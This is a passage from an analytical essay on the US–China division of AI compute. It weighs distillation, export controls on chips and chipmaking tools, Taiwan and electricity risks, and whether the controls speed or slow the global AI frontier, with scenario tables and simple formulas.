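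80,000 Hours reports that Chinese models trail American ones by 6.5 months, though the difference in compute alone would put them 13 months behind. It attributes the smaller gap to distillation, citing an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half the gap and has the same effect as having four times as many chips.

These numbers are consistent with each other, but they probably overstate distillation's effect. 80,000 Hours uses a compute gap of 16 to one. Four times as many chips would cut that to four to one and halve the lag. If the gap is 7.2 to one, the same fourfold gain would cut the lag from 12 months to three and a half, which is shorter than almost every measured lag in general capability. The fourfold estimate also leaves none of the difference to be explained by hiring, efficient design or the division of American compute. A gain of about twofold would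 fit better, but that still assumes distillation accounts for the whole difference.

Kimi K3's uneven results may be a sign of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation explains the model's weakness at exploits. One plausible reason is that American companies block many cyber requests in the public versions of their models, so an imitator has fewer good answers to copy. Government testers switched off some of these safeguards when testing the American models. Distillation also can't start until the stronger model is available, which makes it hard for an imitator to get ahead.

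### Published methods, staff and efficient design

Lennart Heim calls new ideas "compute multipliers" in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024. Once published, they are available to everyone. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, spread this way. Heim says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic largely stopped publishing details of their designs about two years before the interview, but people still pick up valuable methods at San Francisco parties.

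Nobody has measured by how many months this shortens China's lag. The 12-month figure already assumes that all methods reach both blocs at once, so published methods can't explain why the real lag is shorter. If many American methods stay secret, the lag without distillation and the other causes would be longer than 12 months, and those causes would have to be shortening it by more.

Researchers returning to China seem to be only a small part of why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in compute. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their researchers have less compute for testing ideas. Most of the movement Qian describes is from China to the United States. A few returning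 researchers can still bring important methods with them, and Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both came back from the United States.

Scarcity may also have pushed Chinese researchers towards methods that need less compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that after the 2022 controls Chinese research shifted, relative to American research, towards model compression, more efficient inference and other ways of saving compute. The researchers also counted how often developers copied public language-model software around major American policy events. The rate rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The timing fits the controls but doesn't prove that they caused the change, because ChatGPT came out less than two months after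 the first controls and changed research priorities in both countries.

Chinese models are often cheap to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These costs are based on list prices, which include profit margins, so they don't measure efficiency directly. But low running costs matter for developers that can't get enough chips.

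### Will compute start to count for more?

The main objection to expecting a lag of only a few months is that compute may come to matter more, for which Heim gives several reasons. Models that reason for longer before answering need more chips for each user. A developer with few chips can serve fewer users, so it earns less revenue and collects less data for its next model. Once AI systems do much of the research, a developer with ten times as much compute can also run about ten times as many AI researchers.

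AI companies have already shifted compute in this direction. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results), will rise from about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Over the same period, the share of pre-training, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, is projected to fall from 67% to 7%. A follower could once match the leader by copying one efficient large run. It now also needs compute for extensive trial and error, although distillation can replace some of it.

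The evidence on whether this has widened the gap is mixed. Heim said in the interview that the gap could grow again once leading systems needed far more chips. Nearly two years later, most estimates of the general lag are still between four and nine months. GLM-5.2 was further behind on UK AISI's long network attack than on its short tasks, as one would expect if long tasks need more trial and error in training. But UK AISI treats the attack results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests.

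Heim's co-guest Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, doubted that China was short of chips in 2024. He noted that renting them reportedly cost less there than in the United States, and that most large Chinese technology companies had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as American ones. But in October 2026, an H200 server in mainland China cost about three times as much as it had a year earlier.

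Chinese developers say they are short of compute. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to research for its next generation of models. Both men had an interest in blaming chips, but Lin's complaint matches Heim's argument that inference takes compute away from research.

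According to Ahmed, Zhipu has delayed model releases because it lost access to chips. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, and the November 2026 rule makes it harder to rent chips abroad. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the main cause was the loss of chips or the loss of American models to copy.

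## How the division could change by 2030

The compute gap changes whenever one bloc's compute grows faster than the other's. If American compute grows g_A-fold a year and Chinese compute g_C-fold, a starting ratio R₀ becomes, after t years,

R(t) = R₀ × (g_A / g_C)^t

To halve the ratio of American to Chinese compute between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, China would have to multiply its compute each year by a factor about 19% larger than America's, for example 3 against 2.5.

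A single large purchase matters less over time. If China ends 2026 with 4 million H100e, the low case, and its stock then doubles every year, an extra 3 million chips in 2026 would make its total 75% larger at the end of that year, 38% larger a year later and 5% larger at the end of 2030.

Published forecasts of the ratio also differ in whether they compare the compute each country receives in one year or all the compute installed there. The yearly ratio changes much more. If the United States had received 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026, the ratio of compute located in each country would have risen from 7.2 to about 13.

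### Large chip sales to China

In December 2025 McGuire estimated the effect of Nvidia selling China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. By his count, those sales were about 9% and 3% of the computing power of Nvidia's output in those years. China had bought a larger share before the controls, so the assumption was not extreme. The 2026 sales alone would have given China more compute than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. With those chips, four large Chinese companies could each have built a data centre with 750,000 H200s, nearly three times the size of the largest then running. By November 2026 Colossus 2 was about twice the size of one of these hypothetical data centres.

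In the low case, the ratio of American to Chinese compute at the end of 2026 is 11.5 to one (46 million H100e to 4 million). Exporting three million H200s to China would have cut the ratio to 6.6 if Nvidia had made them in addition to its other chips, and to 6.1 if they had come out of other customers' supply. CNAS thinks they should be counted as coming out of other customers' supply, because while production is short, every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies.

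*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) calculates the ratio of American to Chinese new compute in 2026 under different export rules. It assumes that American companies will make chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, that Chinese companies will make the equivalent of 167,000, and that the United States will get 75% of the American chips that don't go to China. With no exports or smuggling, the ratio is 0.75 × 6.89 million / 167,000, or about 31 to one. If smugglers divert 4% of American output to China, the ratio falls to between 11 and 12 to one, because that 4% is larger than China's entire production.

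IFP focused on the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the B300's performance at half the price. Trump declined to approve its export. If China bought 26% of the chips Nvidia planned to make, the United States would get four times as much new compute as China. In the most aggressive case, where other American chip companies also sell freely, China would get 1.1 times as much as the United States.

IFP then repeated the exercise for the H200 in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much as in the Blackwell cases, apart from smaller subsidies, but get 70% as much computing power per dollar. With unlimited sales, the United States would add 1.3 to 4.0 times as much compute as China. If American developers can use 4-bit arithmetic widely, the ratio would be 2.1 to 6.7, because a B300 performs three times as many operations in 4 bits as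 in 8, and the H200 has no 4-bit mode.

None of IFP's cases with chip sales to China happened. China's 2026 supply was about 1.1 million H100e from its own factories, at most 0.1 million from H200s, and perhaps 1.2 million from smuggling, if smugglers kept their 4% share. Using IFP's 75% split, the United States received about nine times as much as China. That is close to IFP's case of a ban with smuggling, even though Washington had approved the sale of 879,000 chips.

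The forecasts were wrong about Chinese demand. McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and IFP expected Beijing's import restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow. A year later, Beijing was still restricting imports of the H200, a much better chip. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow at most 2 million H200s, so American policy still leaves room for a large change in the division of compute if Beijing changes its mind.

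*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, describes a different kind of deal, in which Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the large American cloud companies. Rhodium compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. That ratio was 4.8 to one at the end of 2025 (72% against 15%). Under this deal it peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China also expands its own chip production. American companies could cut off the rented part, so China's compute would be larger but less secure.

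### Tighter control

Anthropic argues for the opposite policy in its May 2026 paper *2028*. It says Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. In its first scenario, the United States tightens the controls, disrupts distillation, and keeps its lead in compute up to 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived.

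Anthropic has a large financial interest in this policy. It competes with the Chinese companies that distil its models, and its newly listed shares value it at more than $1 trillion, according to Miller's *The chip war's next battleground*. The policy also fits Anthropic's views on safety. As Rhodium Group describes the argument, the United States can risk slowing its own development only if controls also slow China's. These motives do not make the claims about compute wrong, but the claims need support from someone with less at stake.

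In Rhodium's second scenario, strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, raises the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 the ratio reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or falls to 5 if production grows quickly.

IFP estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute supply and smuggling another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Losing both would cut China's share of world compute from 15% to about 8% and roughly double the ratio of everyone else's compute to China's, from 5.7 to 11. But smuggled chips already in China will keep working, and BIS may license some rentals, so a doubling within a year requires almost complete enforcement.

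Enforcement has become stricter since the scandal over Jensen Huang. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Rhodium still thinks the most likely result is a muddled path between its two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

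Chinese companies are planning for less compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage could get worse over the next two years. Both companies probably have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which make most of the best Chinese models, are in a weaker position because they lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise more. The controls could therefore hurt China's leading developers more than one would expect from the national ratio.

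In Rhodium's strict scenario, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 12 to 5 in three years. That would require very fast growth in Chinese production, with Chinese compute growing about a third faster than American compute each year, or 3.3-fold if American compute grew 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's optimistic projection of Huawei's output in 2030 is only 12 to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Other Chinese makers would add to that, but a ratio of 5 still looks plausible only if American output grows little after 2028.

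Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are more optimistic about Chinese supply. They expect China's several hundred DUV machines to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. This is compatible with Epoch AI's low estimate of finished chips because memory supply limits chip production more than logic die supply does.

Exports of chipmaking tools to China could change the long-run division of AI compute far more than any decision about H200s. According to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, the Center for Technology and Statecraft projects that if all these exports stopped now, China would make roughly 100 times fewer AI chips than the United States by the mid-2030s. Its analyst Nick Brown expects near parity if the sales continue.

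### A crisis over Taiwan

China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, according to Epoch AI, which modeled a disruption in Taiwan and a wider decoupling between the two economies. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. In 2022 a confidential report for the American chip industry's trade association also warned that losing Taiwan's chips could cut American output by 11% and China's by more, according to a press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a crisis would cost $10 trillion, with losses on all sides, according to The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*.

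These figures describe whole economies, including the phones, cars and appliances that need ordinary chips. The position in AI compute is nearly the reverse, because American chip designers depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, while Huawei now depends on SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* therefore treats a conflict in the strait as a threat to the American AI industry. A tabletop exercise by the research organisation RAND found that dependence on Taiwan gives China a potential asymmetric advantage, and that Washington would have no good options unless it prepared in advance (*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*).

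By a rough calculation, the ratio in the low case would fall from 11.5 to 7.4 if TSMC's factories stopped for all of 2027, nobody outside China added any compute, and Chinese output doubled to 2.2 million H100e. The American bloc would keep a large lead for a while because its installed chips would still work, but it would stop adding the new chips that normally maintain its lead as older ones age.

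China might not manage to double its output during such a crisis, since its factories use foreign tools and materials. American chipmakers also depend on foreign supplies. They buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to Ruberry (2026), *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. The two countries' relative exposure will also change as they build factories. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* warns that a disruption would hurt the United States more if China became independent of Taiwan's factories much sooner. TSMC already runs a factory in Arizona, but it cannot yet replace those in Taiwan.

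### Electricity

China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, and IFP counts this among China's main advantages in AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also puts China ahead in energy, but puts the United States and its partners far ahead in semiconductors. Lawfare points out that export controls cannot affect China's lead in power generation, grid construction and batteries.

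The United States will need much more power to keep up its growth in compute. If it has 72% of the world's 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, those chips would draw about 30 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency. Increasing that compute 2.5-fold in 2027 would take another 45 gigawatts, or 30 if the new chips did 50% more work per watt. Many American projects already wait years for a grid connection, though companies can build their own power plants or move some data centres abroad.

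All the AI chips China makes in 2026 would need only a little over 2 gigawatts of power, even at the poor efficiency of Huawei's chips. Cheap and plentiful power lets China tolerate inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

If grid limits held American compute growth to 2-fold a year through 2030 while Chinese compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 11.5 to 4.7. If Chinese compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the ratio would rise to 36 despite the American power shortage. Electricity could therefore shift the balance towards China only after China had solved most of its chip shortage.

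### The cases side by side

| Case | US-to-China compute ratio | What the ratio compares | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4.8 | compute in the US and compute Chinese firms can use | data, with estimates for smuggling and rentals |
| Shares stay constant (AI Futures Project) | 5 through 2027 | total compute | assumption |
| Export ban, no smuggling (IFP) | 21 to 49 | new compute in 2026 | production estimates, and an assumption of perfect enforcement |
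| Export ban, 4% smuggled (IFP) | 11 to 12 | new compute in 2026 | production estimates, and a smuggling share close to Epoch AI's |
| Unlimited H200 sales (IFP) | 6.7 to 1.3 | new compute in 2026 | assumed Chinese demand |
| B30A sales (IFP) | 4.0 to 0.9 | new compute in 2026 | assumed Chinese demand |
| 3 million H200s in 2026 (McGuire) | 6.1 to 6.6 | total compute outside and inside the Chinese bloc | assumed sales, added to the low case |
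| Rentals through US cloud companies (Rhodium) | 7 in 2027, then 5 or 3 in 2030 | compute in the US and compute Chinese firms can use | scenario |
| Strict enforcement (Rhodium) | 12 in 2027, then 17 or 5 in 2030 | compute in the US and compute Chinese firms can use | scenario |
| American lead of nearly 24 months (Anthropic) | about 20 | total compute of the two blocs | a company's target, converted with the two-bloc model |
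| One year without TSMC | 11.5 falls to 7.4 | total compute outside and inside the Chinese bloc | illustration |
| American power shortage | 11.5 falls to 4.7 by 2030 | total compute outside and inside the Chinese bloc | illustration, with fast Chinese growth |

Only the first row describes something that has happened. The two export-ban rows use production estimates that other analysts can check, but every ratio for 2027 or later depends on assumptions about policy and Chinese factories.

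### Why the date of a takeoff matters

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that an early AI takeoff would favour the United States and a late one would favour China. It expected the United States to keep about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips through 2027 and China about 15%, because China could not replace TSMC's factories that quickly. After that, the American lead would depend on how well export controls were enforced. If enforcement stayed mediocre, China could make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s, and the lead would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strong enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could preserve the lead to 2035 and beyond.

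China's larger electricity supply would also matter more once it had enough chips, so the group thinks China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came in the 2030s. Kokotajlo's latest reported median forecast for the automated coder is mid-2028, at the end of the period that the group considers favourable to the United States.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make about 100 times as much compute as Huawei in 2028, which would leave China very little time to catch up by 2030. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

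AI Futures Project's later *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate, also points to a slower Chinese rise. Using ASML's history as a guide, it forecasts Chinese immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and commercial-scale EUV machines in the late 2030s. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. But China does not need its own DUV machines as long as it can import them, so the later dates help the United States only if its allies stop selling them.

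In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Barath Harithas argues that China can keep up in the near term by concentrating its chips in one project. That project would need only enough chips to match the largest American training run. By 2030, he argues, a single run may need millions of chips, and China's mixture of smuggled, downgraded and domestic ones would no longer be enough. He counts 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. The difference in compute is larger than these counts suggest because 1.9 million of the Chinese chips are H20s and similar weak models.

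China's largest known data centre so far has only about 8% of Colossus 2's capacity, which supports his long-term view better than his near-term one.

Saif Khan, who founded the Center for Technology and Statecraft and worked on export controls in both the Biden and second Trump administrations, expects many of the big decisions to be made over the next five to ten years. Some people in Washington instead expect AI to automate its own research within about a year, which would make current policy decisive. If Khan is right, sales of chipmaking machines deserve more attention than sales of finished chips.

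Rhodium's scenarios suggest that a later takeoff makes the American advantage harder to predict, without clearly making it smaller. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is 7 or 12 in 2027, depending on American policy, but anywhere from 3 to 17 in 2030. If both blocs shared software that improved threefold a year and each ratio held steady, the Chinese bloc would lag by 12 to 15 months at the 2027 ratios and by 7 to 17 months at the 2030 ratios.

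## Whether export controls speed up or slow down the global frontier

Export controls could lead to the best American models arriving sooner and still reduce total AI progress worldwide. The speed of the frontier depends mostly on the leading American developers, because their models are ahead, but total progress also includes what Chinese developers achieve and what each bloc learns from the other.

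### Chips that China can't buy

A chip that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba may go to Microsoft instead. Suppose that without controls China would have 22% of the world's compute and the United States 60%, instead of about 10% and 72%, and that the total would be the same. By the delay formula from the two-bloc model, the controls then bring American compute forward by

ln(72/60) / ln(2.5) = 0.18 / 0.92 = 0.20 years

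or about 2.4 months. If American software improves threefold a year however many chips American developers have, the gain falls to 1.1 months. Chinese developers lose far more. They reach a given amount of compute about 10 months later, or a given capability about five months later if they share the software improvements.

The assumed 22% is probably high, since it implies that American compute would be only 2.7 times China's. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) gives expected AI spending in 2025 as $98 billion for China and $320 billion for four American companies, or 3.3 times as much. If Chinese companies had spent that money on compute at American prices, the gain would be 1.8 months. McGuire estimates that American cloud companies invest seven times as much as Chinese ones. At that ratio the gain would be close to zero, because compute located in the two countries already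 differs by about that much.

Chinese companies might have spent more if better chips had been on sale. The Institute for Progress assumed they would in its scenarios with unlimited H200 sales, where the ratio for new compute fell as low as 1.3 to one. The 2.4-month estimate is therefore generous but not a strict limit.

### Is the supply of chips fixed?

The calculation assumes that every chip denied to China goes to an American buyer. That is roughly true if factories are running at full capacity and other customers are waiting.

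In November 2026, Nvidia's Colette Kress said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company had committed $390 billion to future supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and the latest increase was mainly for memory. It was also absorbing higher costs to keep the prices it had already agreed with customers. When a seller holds prices down and has customers waiting, a cancelled order goes to the next customer.

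TSMC also said in October that demand exceeded supply, after checking its customers' finances and the electricity available to their data centres. It expected supply to be tighter in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

There is also one direct report of Nvidia reallocating capacity, Exame's *Nvidia paralisa fabricação de chips H200 para China e tem nova estratégia* (2026), which draws partly on the Financial Times. According to the article, Nvidia stopped making H200s for China in March 2026 and moved the TSMC capacity to its new Vera Rubin systems. American and Chinese restrictions both contributed to the decision, so American controls explain only part of it. The H200 and Rubin use different generations of TSMC's process, so some of what moved may have been packaging capacity.

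Other chips went to nobody, such as the H20s that Nvidia wrote off in April 2025. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are another case, although it is Beijing that is holding them up. If that number is right, they amount to just over 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2026, or about five days of its growth.

Chipmakers can add capacity over time. TSMC was building and equipping around 20 factories at once, rather than the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It expects to spend more on new capacity from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). But a 3-nanometre factory added to its plans in October will not start mass production until the first half of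 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the same investor call.

The supply of advanced chips is nearly fixed for a year or two but more flexible after that. TSMC builds factories to meet the demand it expects, and it would presumably have expected more if Chinese companies had been free to order. The controls are now four years old, so TSMC may never have built some of the capacity that would have served China.

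How the lost chips divide depends on how strongly sellers and buyers respond to price. Roughly, as long as Chinese orders are a small part of the market,

share redirected = e_d / (e_d + e_s)

where e_d is the percentage by which other buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%, and e_s is the percentage by which chipmakers cut output. With fixed supply, e_s is zero and other buyers get everything. If the two are equal, they get half. The table starts from a world without controls that has 100 units of compute, of which the United States has 60 and China 22. China then loses 12 units.

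| What happens to the 12 units | US compute | World compute | American bloc reaches a given level | World reaches a given total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American buyers get all of them | 72 | 100 | 2.4 months earlier | no change |
| American buyers get half, and nobody makes the rest | 66 | 94 | 1.2 months earlier | 0.8 months later |
| Nobody makes them | 60 | 88 | no change | 1.7 months later |
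| Nobody makes them, and chipmakers also supply 5% less outside China | 57 | 84 | 0.7 months later | 2.3 months later |

### The foundry condition in the H200 rule

The January 2026 rule on the H200 treats capacity as scarce and forbids exporters from delaying American orders or diverting foundry capacity from American users. If exporters fully met these conditions, the licensed H200s would take nothing from American buyers, and blocking them would not speed up American developers.

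Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so it could probably meet those conditions only by selling H200s it has already made. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows for "normal lead times", which is open to interpretation when the normal wait is long.

The condition on diverted capacity covers only foundries, not memory or packaging, although memory accounts for most of Nvidia's latest supply commitments. An H200 needs high-bandwidth memory, and the factories that make that memory could instead make memory for Rubin. The separate promise not to delay American orders would cover such a diversion in principle. Both conditions protect only chips for use in the United States, so neither would cover a delay to an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi.

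### Lost sales and research money

Critics also say that the controls cost American chipmakers revenue that pays for future chips. But a chip barred from China can't both reduce that revenue and speed up an American developer. If Nvidia sells the chip to Microsoft instead of Alibaba, it loses no sale. If nobody buys it, Nvidia loses the revenue and Microsoft gains nothing. The controls can therefore have a large effect on either chipmakers' revenue or American developers' speed, or a smaller effect on both.

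The best evidence of harm comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. It compared American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than market movements would predict, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion across all 156.

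The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their workforce by 6.6%, relative to comparison companies. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably for fear that these would resell the goods. Contrary to the redirected-chips argument, they found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

These numbers are a poor guide to Nvidia in 2026. Most of the affected suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, and probably few had as many other buyers waiting as sellers of AI chips do today. The company accounts end in 2022, so they cover almost none of the period after the chip controls began that October. Crosignani and colleagues didn't report research spending as a main outcome. They found no significant cut in capital spending, which they take as a sign that the suppliers' long-term opportunities had changed little.

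Nvidia's results since then show no shortage of research money. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year before. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57% to $9.2 billion. It paid shareholders $28.1 billion, three times its operating expenses.

If China had still provided 13% of Nvidia's sales, as it did before the H20 ban, without displacing sales elsewhere, Nvidia would have taken in about $17 billion more in the quarter. It probably would not have spent much of that on research, since it already returns more than that to shareholders. Losing China has not worsened its outlook either. In August it was already forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), and in November it raised its growth forecast for the next financial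 year from about 70% to 75%.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) extends the critics' case to the whole industry, putting the cost of disruption at hundreds of billions of dollars and predicting damage to research budgets over the next decade. The wider scope is reasonable, because toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research don't have Nvidia's profits to fall back on. But it gives no figures for research that companies have cut, and a slowdown that takes ten years to appear would come too late to affect an AI takeoff in the next few years.

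### A second supply chain

The controls have also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which could add to world supply later. Crosignani and colleagues provide some of the better causal evidence for this. After BIS listed a Chinese company, the company formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and its total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Revenue also rose at non-American companies that already sold to the listed firms.

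Some of China's push for technological self-reliance would have happened without export controls. The country made self-reliance a national priority in its 13th and 14th five-year plans, the first of which began in 2016. By early 2025 Washington had accepted faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of its policy, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

The new supply is small so far. China's 1.1 million H100e in 2026 is about 2% of the world's stock, which grows by that much in less than ten days. Exame reports that Chinese planners aim to raise output of advanced wafers from fewer than 20,000, presumably a month, to 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. The starting figure is only a third of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity, and wafers are not the tightest limit on chip production.

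Epoch AI's optimistic projection is that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if export controls caused all of that production, and Nvidia's output had stopped growing in 2028, the world would reach the same total compute only about two months sooner. The added chips would not directly advance the American frontier, because they would go to Chinese users.

Duplicating the AI supply chain in two blocs also wastes money. If all the compute China makes in 2026 cost as much as it does at Huawei's Horinger data centre, Chinese buyers would pay about $50 billion more than they would at Colossus 2's costs, though this is a rough estimate from two sites. Duplication also wastes chipmaking machines, which TSMC says are in short supply, because a deep ultraviolet machine at SMIC yields less compute than it could in a more efficient factory.

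### What comes back from Chinese research

Chinese laboratories publish many of the chip-saving methods they find, so American developers can use them too. DeepSeek was the first leading developer to release both the weights and detailed training information for a reasoning model with capabilities close to those of OpenAI's o1. Rhodium Group argued at the time that developers outside China would adopt such techniques without cutting their compute budgets, and would use the savings to build larger models. If so, efficient Chinese methods speed up progress at the frontier.

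A published method that made American developers 20% more efficient would help them as much as all the redirected chips in the first row of the table, but only if they had not already found it and would not soon have found it on their own.

Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese scientists engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies cite them too. American patents hardly ever mention them, possibly because lawyers prefer not to. These findings don't measure how much American developers learned from the models, since a researcher can test a model without adopting anything from it. They also don't show that the chip controls led Chinese developers to release open models, because China was already promoting open-source software before the controls.

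The controls also leave Chinese researchers with fewer chips, which works in the other direction. Suppose each bloc's research rises with the square root of its compute, as in the two-bloc model, and American developers can use a share q of what Chinese research adds. American software progress is then proportional to

√A + q × √C

where A and C are American and Chinese compute. Moving from 60 and 22 units to 72 and 10 raises √A from 7.7 to 8.5 and lowers √C from 4.7 to 3.2. The two changes cancel when q is about 0.48. If American developers can use less than about half of what Chinese research adds, the controls speed up their software progress, and if they can use more, the controls slow it. At q = 0.2, American progress is 5% faster. At q = 1, it is 6% slower. The last case is also the loss in both blocs' combined research if they never duplicate each other's work.

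The true value of q is probably well below a half, because the leading American laboratories work on many of the same problems with more compute and have likely found some of the published methods first. But the formula leaves out any extra inventiveness that comes from scarcity, so it may understate what they get back.

A condition in the H200 rule could reduce this return flow. If a Chinese cloud company rents out H200s bought under licence, neither it nor its customers may transfer the weights of models trained on those chips to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a start-up that rented the chips from publishing the weights of its model.

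### Rivalry and a longer lead

Fear of a rival may also raise investment. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan, as Phenomenal World notes, and competition with China helps companies argue for faster permits and public support. The direction of this effect is clear enough, but its size is unknown. Rivalry with China would exist without export controls, and American companies already have strong commercial reasons to build. While chips are scarce, extra money mostly raises prices. I would give this effect little weight in the short run.

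A longer lead might instead allow American developers to slow down. With shared software that improves threefold a year, China would be about six months behind at a compute ratio of 2.7 to one and 12 months behind at 7.2 to one, so the controls would add nearly six months to the lead. If American developers used all of that extra time to proceed more cautiously, the frontier would arrive up to six months later. That delay is several times longer than the time the redirected chips could save.

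The argument for controls that appeals most to people worried about AI safety is that a larger lead over China would give American developers room to slow down. Whether it would depends on what the leading developers choose to do. The developers with the most compute are all American and compete mainly with one another, so a lead over China gives none of them much room to wait unless they agree to do so together or a government imposes an agreement. There is no public evidence that any of them has slowed down because Chinese models fell further behind.

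### The net effect

In a middle case, America and China would divide compute 3.3 to one without controls, matching their spending ratio, and American buyers get half of the chips China loses under the controls. Without controls, America would then have had 63% of world compute and China 19%. In this case, the controls bring the American frontier forward by about 0.9 months and delay the world's total compute by about 0.6 months. Chinese developers reach a given amount of compute more than eight months later than they would have without controls.

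| Channel | American frontier | Both blocs together | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected chips | 0 to 2.4 months earlier | no change | good for 2026, weaker for longer periods |
| Chips that nobody makes or uses | no change | up to 1.7 months later | H20 write-off, H200s in Hong Kong |
| Less research money for chipmakers | little change at Nvidia | slightly later | none that measures research |
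| Second supply chain | no direct effect | up to two months earlier by 2030 | projections |
| Less Chinese research, some of it shared | earlier if q is below 0.48 | up to 6% less research | assumed formula |
| Efficient methods born of scarcity | earlier | earlier | timing only |
| Fear of a rival | earlier | earlier | weak |
| Longer lead | up to six months later | later | none so far |

The rows can't be summed, because some are mutually exclusive and others are guesses. But unless American developers use their longer lead to slow down, the controls probably speed up the American frontier slightly, by something like a month. That is far too little to notice in forecasts that move by a year or more when someone updates a parameter. The controls probably slow the two blocs' combined progress, since Chinese developers lose much more time than American ones gain.

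### Supporters and critics

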